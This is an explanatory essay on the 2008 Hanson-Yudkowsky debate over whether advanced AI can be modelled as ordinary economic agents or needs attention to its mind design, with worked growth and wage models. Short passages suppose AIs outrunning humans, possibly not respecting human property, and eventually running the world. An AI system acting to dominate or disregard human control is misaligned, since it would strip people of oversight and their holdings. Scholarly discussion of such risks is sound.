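# Advanced AI as Homo Economicus or as Agents of Unknown Design

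## How the dispute began and the terms it uses

Economists describe people by what they want, what they can afford and what they choose, and say very little about how the mind makes the choice. In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed whether this approach would also work for advanced AI. Yudkowsky complained on 8 December that Hanson filled his forecasts with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, replied the next day that, to a first approximation, economists usually cannot tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans.

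Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Since 12 November they had been debating on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both wrote, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They nicknamed this jump "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from unnoticed to dominant within weeks, though he held that his argument would also work if the rise took two years. Hanson thought a large acceleration was possible within the next century, but he expected it to spread across many competing developers and their customers.

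The argument about agents came late, when both men were tiring of the debate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later reprinted their posts with the comments they had left under them. On 7 December Hanson tried to wrap up, and wrote that the main disagreement was whether one AI project could race far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky commented that this passed over a weak point, since AIs as a group might still outrun humans. The next day, in a post called "True Sources of Disagreement", he wrote that he objected most to the black boxes in Hanson's analyses. Hanson replied in the comments that any model of minds fit for forecasting world trends must leave out detail, and on 9 December he wrote a separate post about this. Commenting on that post, Yudkowsky conceded that, apart from their power to enlarge and redesign themselves, AIs are "more like economic agents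 than humans are". So neither man thought advanced AI would be too muddled for economics, but they disagreed about what an economist loses by treating AIs as black boxes. The posts continued that week, and the two debated again in person in 2011 without settling the question.

### The agent in economic models

*Homo economicus*, or economic man, is the idealised agent in economic models. It has stable, consistent preferences and always picks the best option it can afford. The idea owes much to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that political economy studies the effects of the pursuit of wealth and sets aside almost every other motive except dislike of work and a taste for luxury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, early neoclassical economists such as William Stanley Jevons then supposed that consumers maximise their own happiness. Twentieth-century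 economists dropped the assumption about happiness and kept only the idea that consumers rank their options.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives two conditions that nearly every model places on that ranking. Completeness means that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries, and blueberries to strawberries, also prefers cherries to strawberries. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose Ann starts with strawberries, and prefers blueberries to strawberries, cherries to blueberries, and strawberries to cherries. She will pay a small fee to swap her strawberries for blueberries, another to swap those for cherries, and a third to get her strawberries back, which leaves her with what she started with, less the three fees.

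Economists usually also assume that preferences are settled before the agent chooses, rarely change, and do not depend on how the options are described. Income and prices determine which options the agent can afford, and it chooses the one it ranks highest. If the price of bread rises, a shopper can no longer afford some baskets of goods but still ranks all the baskets in the same order. Few economists believe that real people meet all these conditions. Experiments have found systematic violations, and most economists treat the conditions as a starting point.

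"Utility" in this setting is a number that marks an option's place in the ranking. It does not measure pleasure, and nobody in the model seeks it or stores it up. For choices with certain results the order of the numbers is all that matters. Choices with uncertain results need more, because the agent has to weigh how good each outcome would be against how likely it is. Expected utility does this by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

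EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the walker assigns 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 7 to a walk with the umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to a soaking, and the chance of rain is 40 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so the walker takes it. If the chance of rain is 20 per cent, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 8, so the walker leaves it at home. The utility scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Doubling every utility and adding three changes the original comparison from 6 against 7 to 15 against 17, and the walker still takes the umbrella.

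The walker need not do any of this arithmetic. A theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility for some set of utilities. The conditions include completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence requires that if two gambles differ in only one prize, the agent ranks the gambles in the same order as it ranks those two prizes. An observer can therefore test whether a person or a program chooses this way by offering gambles and recording which ones it takes.

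Hausman stresses that calling people utility maximisers does not specify what they prefer, so even an ascetic who gives everything away can satisfy every condition above. Self-interest is a further assumption, which economists make because they think people in markets are driven mainly by the desire for wealth and more consumption. In his post of 9 December, Hanson gave a blunter list of what economists assume unless they have a reason to be more realistic. People are identical, live forever, have selfish, material and stable desires, know everything, make no mental mistakes and enforce every deal perfectly. They are also risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble only by its average payout.

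### Two meanings of "black box"

The black box Yudkowsky complains about is an old modelling habit. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, trace it to a practical difficulty. Jevons doubted in 1871 that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and economists built their theory on the assumption that the workings of the brain would stay unknown. In the 1940s, proponents of revealed preference theory avoided the difficulty by equating what a person prefers with what the person chooses. They required only consistency, so someone who has shown that they prefer A to B should not later pick B over A. Camerer and his co-authors think this was sensible while nobody could look inside the brain, and argue that neuroscience has since begun to make that possible. Many economists still leave the brain's workings out of their models, because a model with few parts is easier to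 solve.

Even in this tradition, economists cannot treat the agent entirely as a black box, because inferring preferences from choices always requires some assumption about what the agent believes. Hausman's example is Romeo, who takes poison believing that Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. An observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would reach the absurd conclusion that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. The needed assumption about beliefs is often easy to supply for humans, but it may not be for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

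Engineers use the same phrase for a different problem. They build today's AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal over many steps) by training large neural networks. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this process routinely leaves the agents' goals and behaviour opaque. Engineers can print out all the hundreds of billions of numbers in such a network and still not know what goal the system is pursuing.

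A black box is an agent that someone deliberately describes only by its choices. An economist can treat a trading program as a black box even if all its code is public. An opaque system is a trained AI system whose inner workings even its makers cannot fully read when they try. Yudkowsky's 2008 objection was to black boxes. He wanted Hanson to consider what happens when someone opens the agents and changes their mind design, meaning how their minds are built, including their size, speed, software and goals.

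### Emulations, production and doubling times

Much of Hanson's thinking about machine minds began with brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the person would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

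Ems, or emulations of human brains, remain hypothetical. Researchers have models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly that recover known circuit dynamics. But nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Ems matter to the dispute because they would start out with human wants and habits, so an economist could apply a model of people to them with few changes. Yudkowsky objected in part that Hanson's model of AIs looked no different from his model of ems, although an AI need not resemble a human at all.

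The two also argued over growth, and here the vocabulary comes from equations. A production function gives the output of an economy for any combination of inputs. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the paper that came up repeatedly in the December exchange, starts from a standard form that economists know as Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

Y is the rate of output, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. A is the general level of technology, and a higher A means more output from the same inputs. The exponents determine how much each input affects output. Hanson set them at 0.25 for labour (α), 0.5 for other capital (β) and 0.02 for ordinary computers (γ). Doubling labour alone then raises output by about 19 per cent, doubling other capital raises it by about 41 per cent, and doubling ordinary computers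 raises it by a little over 1 per cent. Because the exponents add up to less than one, doubling all three inputs together less than doubles output.

Machines intelligent enough to replace human workers enter this equation through L, which becomes the sum of human and machine labour. A machine worker adds to L just as a person does, and both are black boxes, since the equation has no symbol for how either thinks.

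A growth model combines such an equation with others that describe how the inputs and the technology change over time. Economists often report the result as a doubling time, the time output takes to double at a steady growth rate. When growth compounds continuously, this is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate. At 4.3 per cent a year, Hanson's figure for a world without machine intelligence, output doubles in about 16 years. At 40 per cent, added once a year, it doubles in about two, since 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. When Hanson let machines substitute for human workers, values he called conservative gave growth of 45 per cent a year and a doubling time of 18 months. By December 2008 he guessed that the doubling time would be between a week and a month. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year, so Hanson, like Yudkowsky, was forecasting upheaval.

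### The positions and what divides them

Hanson would model AI systems as ordinary economic agents and add detail only where a given problem needs it. Yudkowsky would start with the agents' internal design, because he expects differences in mind design to dominate the outcome. Hadfield and Koh hold a third position, that AI agents require new theories and methods, not just existing models with the humans relabelled as AIs.

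Experiments can test some of the differences between the two views, above all whether competition and training push AI systems towards the consistency of *homo economicus*. It is partly a theoretical question whether a market reaches the same prices and trades regardless of how its traders work internally. Growth economists face a related choice when they decide how to count AI as labour (L) in their models. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person might count as a thousand workers, or as something that no number of workers could match. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about whether AI agents that produced most of the world's output would keep respecting human property.

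## Hanson's case for modelling AI systems as ordinary economic agents

*Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, which Hanson posted on 9 December 2008, opens with a common complaint about economists. Supporters of rent control, tariffs or the gold standard tend to object that economic models neglect something important and make false assumptions. Hanson agreed with both objections. Nobody can solve a model that includes everything, so an economist always has to decide "what neglected factors and false assumptions would most mislead us".

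Hanson found it odd to hear economic models criticised as too human, since most critics think they are not human enough. Economists usually start from assumptions as stark as the physicist's point masses and frictionless surfaces. Their agents have no body, no childhood and no need for sleep, so replacing a person with an AI would leave the equations unchanged. This is why Hanson said that economists usually cannot tell whether they are modelling a human or an AI.

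Economists drop these assumptions when a problem calls for it. They need agents who die when they study life insurance, for example, but can let them live forever when they study the price of wheat. Hanson listed the usual refinements, including agents who are altruistic or spiteful, differ in ability and information, or make mistakes. He thought the skill was in knowing which details matter in a given context, rather than adding as many as possible.

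This puts the burden on the critic to name a difference between AIs and people and show that it changes the conclusion, but it does not show that no such difference exists. A model can also contain assumptions about humans without describing its agents' minds. For example, an economist may leave out how workers think but still assume that a new worker takes twenty years to raise, or that each worker can be in only one place at a time. Hanson's own suggestions for modelling AIs mostly concern assumptions like these.

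### Copies, backups and open minds

Hanson wrote that AIs, like ems, could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. Unlike ems, they might also be able to buy and sell parts of their minds and show others what goes on inside them. He listed these abilities almost without comment, but each changes a familiar part of an economic model.

Copying matters most for growth. In an ordinary model, the supply of workers rises only as fast as people have and raise children. If a trained worker is software that a firm can copy, labour behaves like a manufactured good, and the firm will keep making copies until one more would not earn back the cost of the computer it runs on.

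Backups make risks less harmful to an AI, because if its computer burns down, it loses only what it has done since it last saved. An employer could pay for speed when it matters, renting fast hardware for an urgent job and slow hardware for a routine one. A market in mind parts would let an AI improve itself by buying new ones, and Hanson thought this covered the self-redesign that Yudkowsky accused him of leaving out.

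An AI that could reveal its internals might ease the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully see their goals or effort. It could prove to a customer that it believed what it said or meant to do what it promised. Hanson warned, quoting his own earlier paper, that a mind might display sincere beliefs while moving its self-deception back into the process that produced them. He suggested audit trails to show where beliefs came from. Today's trained systems are opaque even to their makers, so an AI agent can offer a trading partner little such proof.

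### Judging a model by its predictions

Hanson did not cite Milton Friedman, but his argument belongs to a tradition that Friedman did much to establish with his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what they want it to predict, not by how realistic its assumptions are. In one of his examples, leaves grow more densely on the sunny side of a tree. Someone could correctly predict this by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given where its neighbours are, even though leaves do not deliberate. He also argued that an expert billiards player plays as if he had worked out the geometry of every shot. Friedman thought that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because a firm that fell far short of this would probably not stay in business for long.

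If Friedman is right, an economist need not care whether an AI deliberates, calculates or does something we have no name for, as long as the forecasts of prices, wages and growth are accurate. Simulated markets offer some support for this, since they can run well even when the traders are very simple programs.

Daniel Hausman's essay *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) makes a standard objection to judging an economic theory only by how well it has predicted so far. He compares this to judging a used car by a road test alone. The test is short and covers only some conditions, so a buyer who wants to know how the car will do next winter, or on a mountain, has good reason to inspect the parts. Similarly, an economist whose theory has predicted well should still care about its assumptions when conditions are about to change.

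The objection is unusually strong here because economists had tested their models only on economies of people, so in 2008 there was no record of predictions about an economy of AIs by which to judge those models. But Hausman's buyer knows something about engines and has one to look at, whereas nobody in 2008 had a working design for an advanced AI. Hanson later made a similar point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He thought that people who do useful work on a problem in advance usually start from a concrete design, and seldom from an abstract description. That reply was stronger in 2008 than it is now, when engineers can examine highly capable systems, even if they understand only part of what they find.

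### The dispute over vetted abstractions

Hanson had objected to Yudkowsky's "unvetted abstractions" before Yudkowsky complained about black boxes. An abstraction here is a simplified category or relationship that someone carries over from familiar cases to a new one. Hanson wanted forecasters to use abstractions that had already worked in other cases. Yudkowsky agreed that untested abstractions often go wrong ("go kerplooie", in his words), but he did not see why that should favour models full of human-like agents.

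He asked readers to compare two models. One was his own, which he called "Moore's Researchers" after Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computing power per dollar to double every eighteen months or two years. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and that the engineers are themselves ems running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The whole endless series would fit into three years. Yudkowsky wrote the continuous version as

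dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

If y is the logarithm of computer speed, the speed itself is 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. Yudkowsky expected the curve to hold for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have continued, but he did not expect speed to become infinite.

The other model was Hanson's in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Yudkowsky pointed out that both models were of a new kind and described a world nobody had observed, and that most economists would probably reject the conclusions of both. Conclusions aside, he thought past experience constrained the mathematics of Hanson's model no more than that of the other, and possibly less. He suspected that Hanson's real objection was something else.

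Hanson replied, in comments that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, that most readers of the blog were in no position to judge. He thought the people to ask were the thousands of specialists who had spent decades testing models of how whole economies grow. Yudkowsky answered that he would not necessarily trust them, because their profession had never required them to deal with nonhumans. He expected them to have standards "that worked for describing humans, full stop". He also disliked being asked to defer to a community instead of being shown how well the evidence fitted particular models. A reader who commented on Hanson's post added that an economist has little to gain from a paper concluding that the profession's core ideas would not apply to some imaginary society.

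Hanson said, correctly, that he had offered more than an appeal to authority. He noted that a research laboratory such as Intel's will trade some of its workers' speed, measured in hours per week, for lower salaries or more experience, so a model in which only speed counts "misses an awful lot". The day before, he had objected that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, and that together they nearly always produce ordinary exponential growth. Anyone can make a model grow to infinity by picking two of these factors and leaving out diminishing returns, the tendency of each further effort to yield less than the last. Hanson also asked Yudkowsky which unnecessary human details economists supposedly kept in their models.

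Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, an economist who had written a guest post for the debate, and Hanson preferred his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already heard Hanson's arguments. Hanson admitted that Jones had read the growth paper and liked it, though he and Jones had never discussed Yudkowsky's ideas. Hanson had once sent Jones a link to one of Yudkowsky's posts, and he offered to pass on the reply by email. The printed exchange ends with Yudkowsky accepting.

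Specialists had tested the form of equation that Hanson used, but only on economies in which every worker was a person. They had never tested the step his results depend on, in which an economy builds its own workers at a falling price. His model has no human psychology in it, but the surplus human detail he asked about is in the numbers, which he chose to match an economy run by people and mostly kept after machines took over the work. Decades of research do count against Yudkowsky's habit of leaving out diminishing returns, since AIs doing research would presumably find the easy ideas first, as people do.

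### Wages that rise and then fall

Hanson's paper, which cites nothing later than 1998, adds a second equation to the production function Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ. It describes what people do with the output:

Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

C is consumption, P is the cost of a computer, and K′, M′ and U′ are the yearly growth in the stocks of ordinary capital, ordinary computers and machine workers. The new term is U′, because this economy can spend its output on making workers.

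Investors decide when that happens. Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest on the money and also loses as computers get cheaper. To be worth buying, the computer must therefore earn each year

(I + c) × P

where I is the interest rate and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, c is about 0.35. Suppose that the interest rate is 50 per cent, which would be plausible in an economy growing almost that fast, and that a computer able to do a person's job costs $40,000. It must earn about $34,000 a year.

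As long as people will do the work for less than a machine costs, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers complement people, making human labour more valuable, and wages rise in line with output per person, which is 2.8 per cent a year with Hanson's numbers. Rising wages and falling computer prices must eventually meet, and after that no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job. Two years later the computer costs $20,000 and the wage is $17,000. Wages keep halving every two years, and Hanson notes that they could fall below what a person needs to live.

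Total output grows rapidly in the meantime, but the number of machine workers grows even faster, doubling about every ten months, so output per mind also halves every two years. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that growing populations tend to use up any gain in production. People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, though the equations do not show that they would.

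The switch is sudden partly because, in this version, machines become suited to every human job at the same moment. Hanson therefore builds a second model in which jobs differ in how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move on to those where it is larger. Each job done well makes the others more valuable, so people in the remaining jobs gain when machines do the rest.

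Hanson gives an example in which the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the range as in the job one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but human workers now share the pay from one-quarter of the jobs instead of three-quarters, and by the same equations their wages fall by about a fifth.

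Wages might not collapse. They could keep rising if the human advantage in the last few jobs grew without limit and quickly enough. They could also rise if customers continued to pay specifically for human service, perhaps for the status of having a real person wait on them. A third model, which separates hardware, software and education from other capital, does not change the main results.

### What it takes to double output in months or weeks

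Hanson's growth rates come from two short formulas. Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and c, as before, the rate at which computers get cheaper. Without machine workers, output grows at

g = (a + αn + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

With them, labour's exponent joins that of computers:

g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets a at 1 per cent and n at 1.5 per cent, with computer prices halving every two years. With his exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for α, β and γ, the formula without machine workers gives output growth of 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year. The formula with them gives 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45 per cent. Because this rate compounds continuously, output is 57 per cent larger after a year.

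The fraction's numerator becomes five times as large because labour's quarter of the exponent, which used to depend on slow population growth, now depends on fast-improving computers. The denominator halves because workers are now among the things an economy can make more of by reinvesting its output.

Hanson reports four of the cases below. The doubling time is 16 years in the one without machine workers, and 18 months, 27 months and under six months in the other three. The remaining cases come from putting different values into the same formulas.

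| Assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, with Hanson's main values | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep jobs with an exponent of 0.016 | 40% | 21 months |
| People keep jobs with an exponent of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |
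| All exponents 20% higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
| All exponents 28% higher | about 840% | 1 month |
| All exponents 29.4% higher | about 3,400% | 1 week |
| All exponents 30% higher | no steady rate | none |

In the rows with higher exponents, technology improves more slowly, so that growth without machine workers stays at about its old rate.

Growth would be 40 per cent instead of Hanson's 45 under only slightly gloomier assumptions, for example if computer prices halved every 27 months instead of every 24. But almost all of this growth depends on prices continuing to fall. If computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy that had replaced all its workers with machines would grow no faster than it did with human workers.

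Doubling times of months or weeks require the exponents to add up to almost one. Hanson's add up to only 0.77, which he calls conservative, noting that growth theorists often assume that doubling every input at least doubles output. With his exponents, a one-month doubling would require computer prices to halve every five weeks. As the total approaches one, the denominator in the growth formula approaches zero and the growth rate rises sharply. Output doubles in a month if the exponents are 28 per cent higher, and the formula breaks down if they are 30 per cent higher. No measurement of a human economy could determine the exponents that precisely. The model also assumes that factories and computers appear as soon as someone pays for them, which is a mild simplification if output doubles every eighteen months but a drastic one if it doubles every week.

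The paper also finds very fast growth in a variation where technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed pace, so that the more an economy produces, the better it gets at producing. Hanson chooses values that again give a doubling time of 16 years without machine workers. He then lets machines take over a little human work, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and the doubling time drops to 13 months. (The rounded values he prints give nearly 15 months because the result is so sensitive to small changes.) At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and output accelerates without end. Hanson's equations, with a standard assumption about learning, can therefore produce the kind of runaway growth that he objected to in Moore's Researchers. He set the variation aside to remain conservative, which is reasonable if the aim is a lower estimate but is not evidence that technology improves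 at a fixed pace.

In 2008 Hanson guessed a doubling time of between a week and a month, which did not come from the paper's main case. Yudkowsky had first written six months, a figure he took from the paper, and changed it when Hanson corrected him. The guess fits Hanson's statement on 7 December that historical trends pointed to a transition within the next century to growth two or three orders of magnitude faster. Starting from a 16-year doubling time, that means doubling in about two months or about six days, respectively. Such extrapolations have not done well on timing so far. The growth paper cites an earlier projection by Hanson in which the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, with large uncertainty, but in 2025 the economy was still growing by a few per cent a year.

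According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the coming decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Hanson's main case adds about 41, but it describes an economy after machines have replaced human labour, not the years before.

Part of the disagreement concerns the jobs that machines cannot yet do. In Hanson's model these jobs slow growth, but a human-only exponent of 0.05 only lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links,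 so the large gains come late.

### Hanson's position since the debate

Hanson has continued to treat AIs as agents to whom existing economics applies. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano the argument that the principal-agent problem becomes much worse when the agent is very intelligent. Hanson said the economic literature on the problem contains no such result. Christiano had replied that this was not what he meant, and that he was worried about who ends up with the wealth. Hanson also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. The boom has since gone much further than those earlier booms.

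Hanson takes the collapse in wages seriously enough to have designed a policy for it in *robots took most jobs insurance*. A fund of shares, bonds and property would issue two kinds of claim. Workers would buy claims that pay out if machines suddenly took most jobs, for example if the share of people in the labour force fell from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years. Investors would buy claims that pay out if this did not happen by a set date. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a risk of 1 per cent a year would cost about $300 a year. The scheme works only if courts and markets still honour such claims after machines have taken most jobs.

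In Info-Tech's 2026 interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson still counted trade, law and money among the inventions that people will not outgrow, along with language and cities. He also expected more capable AIs to run the world eventually, much as farmers displaced foragers and industrial societies displaced farmers, and he advised those left behind to join the new world as best they could.

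Hanson did not seem especially alarmed by this. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones, and that future AIs are literally our descendants in the sense used by the general theory of natural selection. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or fearing it because it is different, and he published a post called "Don't Other AIs" in September 2026. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered the charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He agreed that the worry is about an uncontrolled "other", but asked whether that is always the bad sort of othering. The accusation does not help settle which economic model is right, since people can dislike a difference and still be correct that it matters.

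Hanson's recent writing is mostly about other subjects, and nearly all his posts in October 2026 were about culture and morality. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that the present world order will probably collapse. He told Info-Tech that he now feared, and perhaps expected, a longer wait for the future he described in *The Age of Em*, although he still gave ems a substantial chance of being the first human-level AI.

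He also explained in that interview that he wrote a whole book about ems, rather than AI in general, because the range of possible AIs is vast, even now that large language models exist, and therefore hard to analyse. An em is much easier to predict because so much is known about human brains and what they are inclined to do. His simple agents of 2008 required no such knowledge, but to describe a machine economy in detail he chose the one kind of machine mind whose design he already knew something about.

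## Yudkowsky's case for looking inside the agents

Yudkowsky thought the future would mostly belong to minds far less familiar than ems. In "True Sources of Disagreement", the post in which he complained about black boxes, he described humanity as a "tiny human dot" in the space of possible mind designs. People differ a good deal in character and talent, but their brains share one inherited design and are about the same size and speed. An AI's builders can change all of this, and so can the AI if it is able to modify itself. He did not think economists could ignore such changes just because they were hard to analyse.

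Yudkowsky thought AIs would be closer to economic agents than people are, so he was not warning that they would be too irrational for economics. He had once written that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart, or would at least need far more policing. This puzzled Hanson, since economists think they understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had meant selfish beings with human limits. A human investor cannot watch every investment at once or read an adviser's mind, and so depends partly on other people's honesty. An AI might be able to watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, so it would have a milder principal-agent problem than any person has.

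Yudkowsky could accept that an AI would choose much as *homo economicus* does. He objected that the economist's description leaves out how capable the agent is and how quickly its capability can change. Two agents can have equally consistent preferences even if one has a thousand times the other's brainpower.

### More minds, faster minds, bigger minds, better minds

Yudkowsky complained that the minds in Hanson's models become cheaper and more numerous but "aren't even any faster, let alone smarter". Hanson answered that he had written explicitly about communities of faster ems. He had, although the equations in his growth paper have no separate term for speed. Yudkowsky's larger point was that adding minds, speeding them up, enlarging them and redesigning them are different changes, and an economist can know the returns to one without knowing the returns to the others.

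Yudkowsky compared ten thousand researchers working for one year with a hundred researchers working for a hundred years. Both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years, but he denied that the first could do the work of the second. Researchers often cannot choose their next step until they have seen the result of the last, and the small group has a century to build on its findings while the large group has only a year. A hundred researchers who thought a hundred times faster could do a century of thinking in a year. An economist who simply adds up labour would wrongly treat them as equivalent to ten thousand ordinary researchers.

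This distinction is the best supported of Yudkowsky's, because anyone who has managed a project has seen tasks that extra staff cannot shorten. His example obscures the fact that crops would still take as long to grow, clinical trials to run and concrete to set, so the fast researchers would spend much of their year waiting unless they could replace experiments with thought.

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to illustrate the effects of brain size and design. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human brain, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can. Chimpanzees also share about 95 per cent of human DNA, but they do not understand 95 per cent of what humans understand. Neither claim is controversial, and the first shows that counting heads is a bad way to compare abilities when minds differ this much. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of brain size,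 because human and chimpanzee brains also differ in organisation. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, but elephants have no technology. The DNA comparison is weaker still, because nobody knows how much ability to expect from each shared percentage point.

Culture also complicates the comparison. Hanson distinguished the architecture of a mind from its content, and thought that most of what people inherit is content that has built up steadily over time. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer consists of language, mathematics and tools that the engineer learned from others. If that explains most of human success, a cleverly designed AI would still need to acquire an enormous amount of content, and others could acquire it too. But chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes never learned to talk like children, so some difference in the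 brain must come first.

### How much room there is above the human brain

Yudkowsky wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, also gives off about a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires for a one-bit operation at room temperature.

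Yudkowsky needed all three figures because a brain running a million times faster would need faster components and signals that crossed it in a millionth of the time. It would also perform a million times as many operations each second, so a brain that now uses 20 watts would use 20 million watts unless each operation became far more efficient. He concluded that physics would allow this speedup without shrinking the brain, cooling it or using quantum computing.

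The numbers are reasonably sound. Elsewhere he put neurons at 200 cycles a second and processors at two billion, a ratio of ten million. One reader calculated that the thermodynamic minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules and asked whether the brain uses a million times that. If 100 trillion synapses share 20 watts and each is active about once a second, each activation uses about 70 million times the minimum.

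All this shows that there is room for improvement, but not that anyone knows how to use it. No ordinary computer chip works close to the thermodynamic minimum. Another reader objected that clock speeds are a poor guide because a neuron stores its memory where it does its work, while a processor spends much of its time fetching data from elsewhere. Today's language models do write many times faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster. The argument from physics also concerns only speed, so by itself it supports only the possibility of the same mind running faster.

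Yudkowsky argued that minds could be better designed than ours because evolution is a poor designer. It built the retina backwards, with the wiring in front of the cells that detect light, and he saw no reason to think that it had done better with the software of thought. He added that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, "we would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence instead". This would make humans close to the least intelligent creatures that can do science.

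A reader pointed out a gap in this argument. Perhaps slightly less intelligent brains could also have invented technology, though with a lower chance in any given century, and our ancestors happened to evolve bigger brains first. Humans would then be somewhat above the minimum intelligence needed to invent technology. Yudkowsky's argument is still good reason to doubt that intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level, but it doesn't establish how steeply intelligence can rise beyond that.

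Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the steepness two days later. Hanson agreed that evolution's stupidity leaves substantial improvements to find, but did not accept that they would be easy to find quickly. Yudkowsky replied that one could get well past the human level just by correcting visible flaws. He said scientists spend most of their time on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, and he thought cutting out this waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

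Hanson had the stronger argument here. A machine doesn't need bathroom breaks, but researchers usually learn that an idea is a dead end only by pursuing it. Someone who could avoid every dead end would already know most of the answer. In his thousandfold figure, Yudkowsky therefore assumes much of the ability that the figure is supposed to explain.

Yudkowsky also used what he called the "antiprediction" to make large claims seem less extravagant. He told of a man who put his chance of winning a new lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. "You won't win" sounds like a bold forecast to this man, but it only corrects the undue attention he has given to one ticket. Television aliens tend to have two arms, two legs and a sense of humour. Someone who says that real aliens will not find jokes funny is likewise only declining to bet on a very small part of the possibilities.

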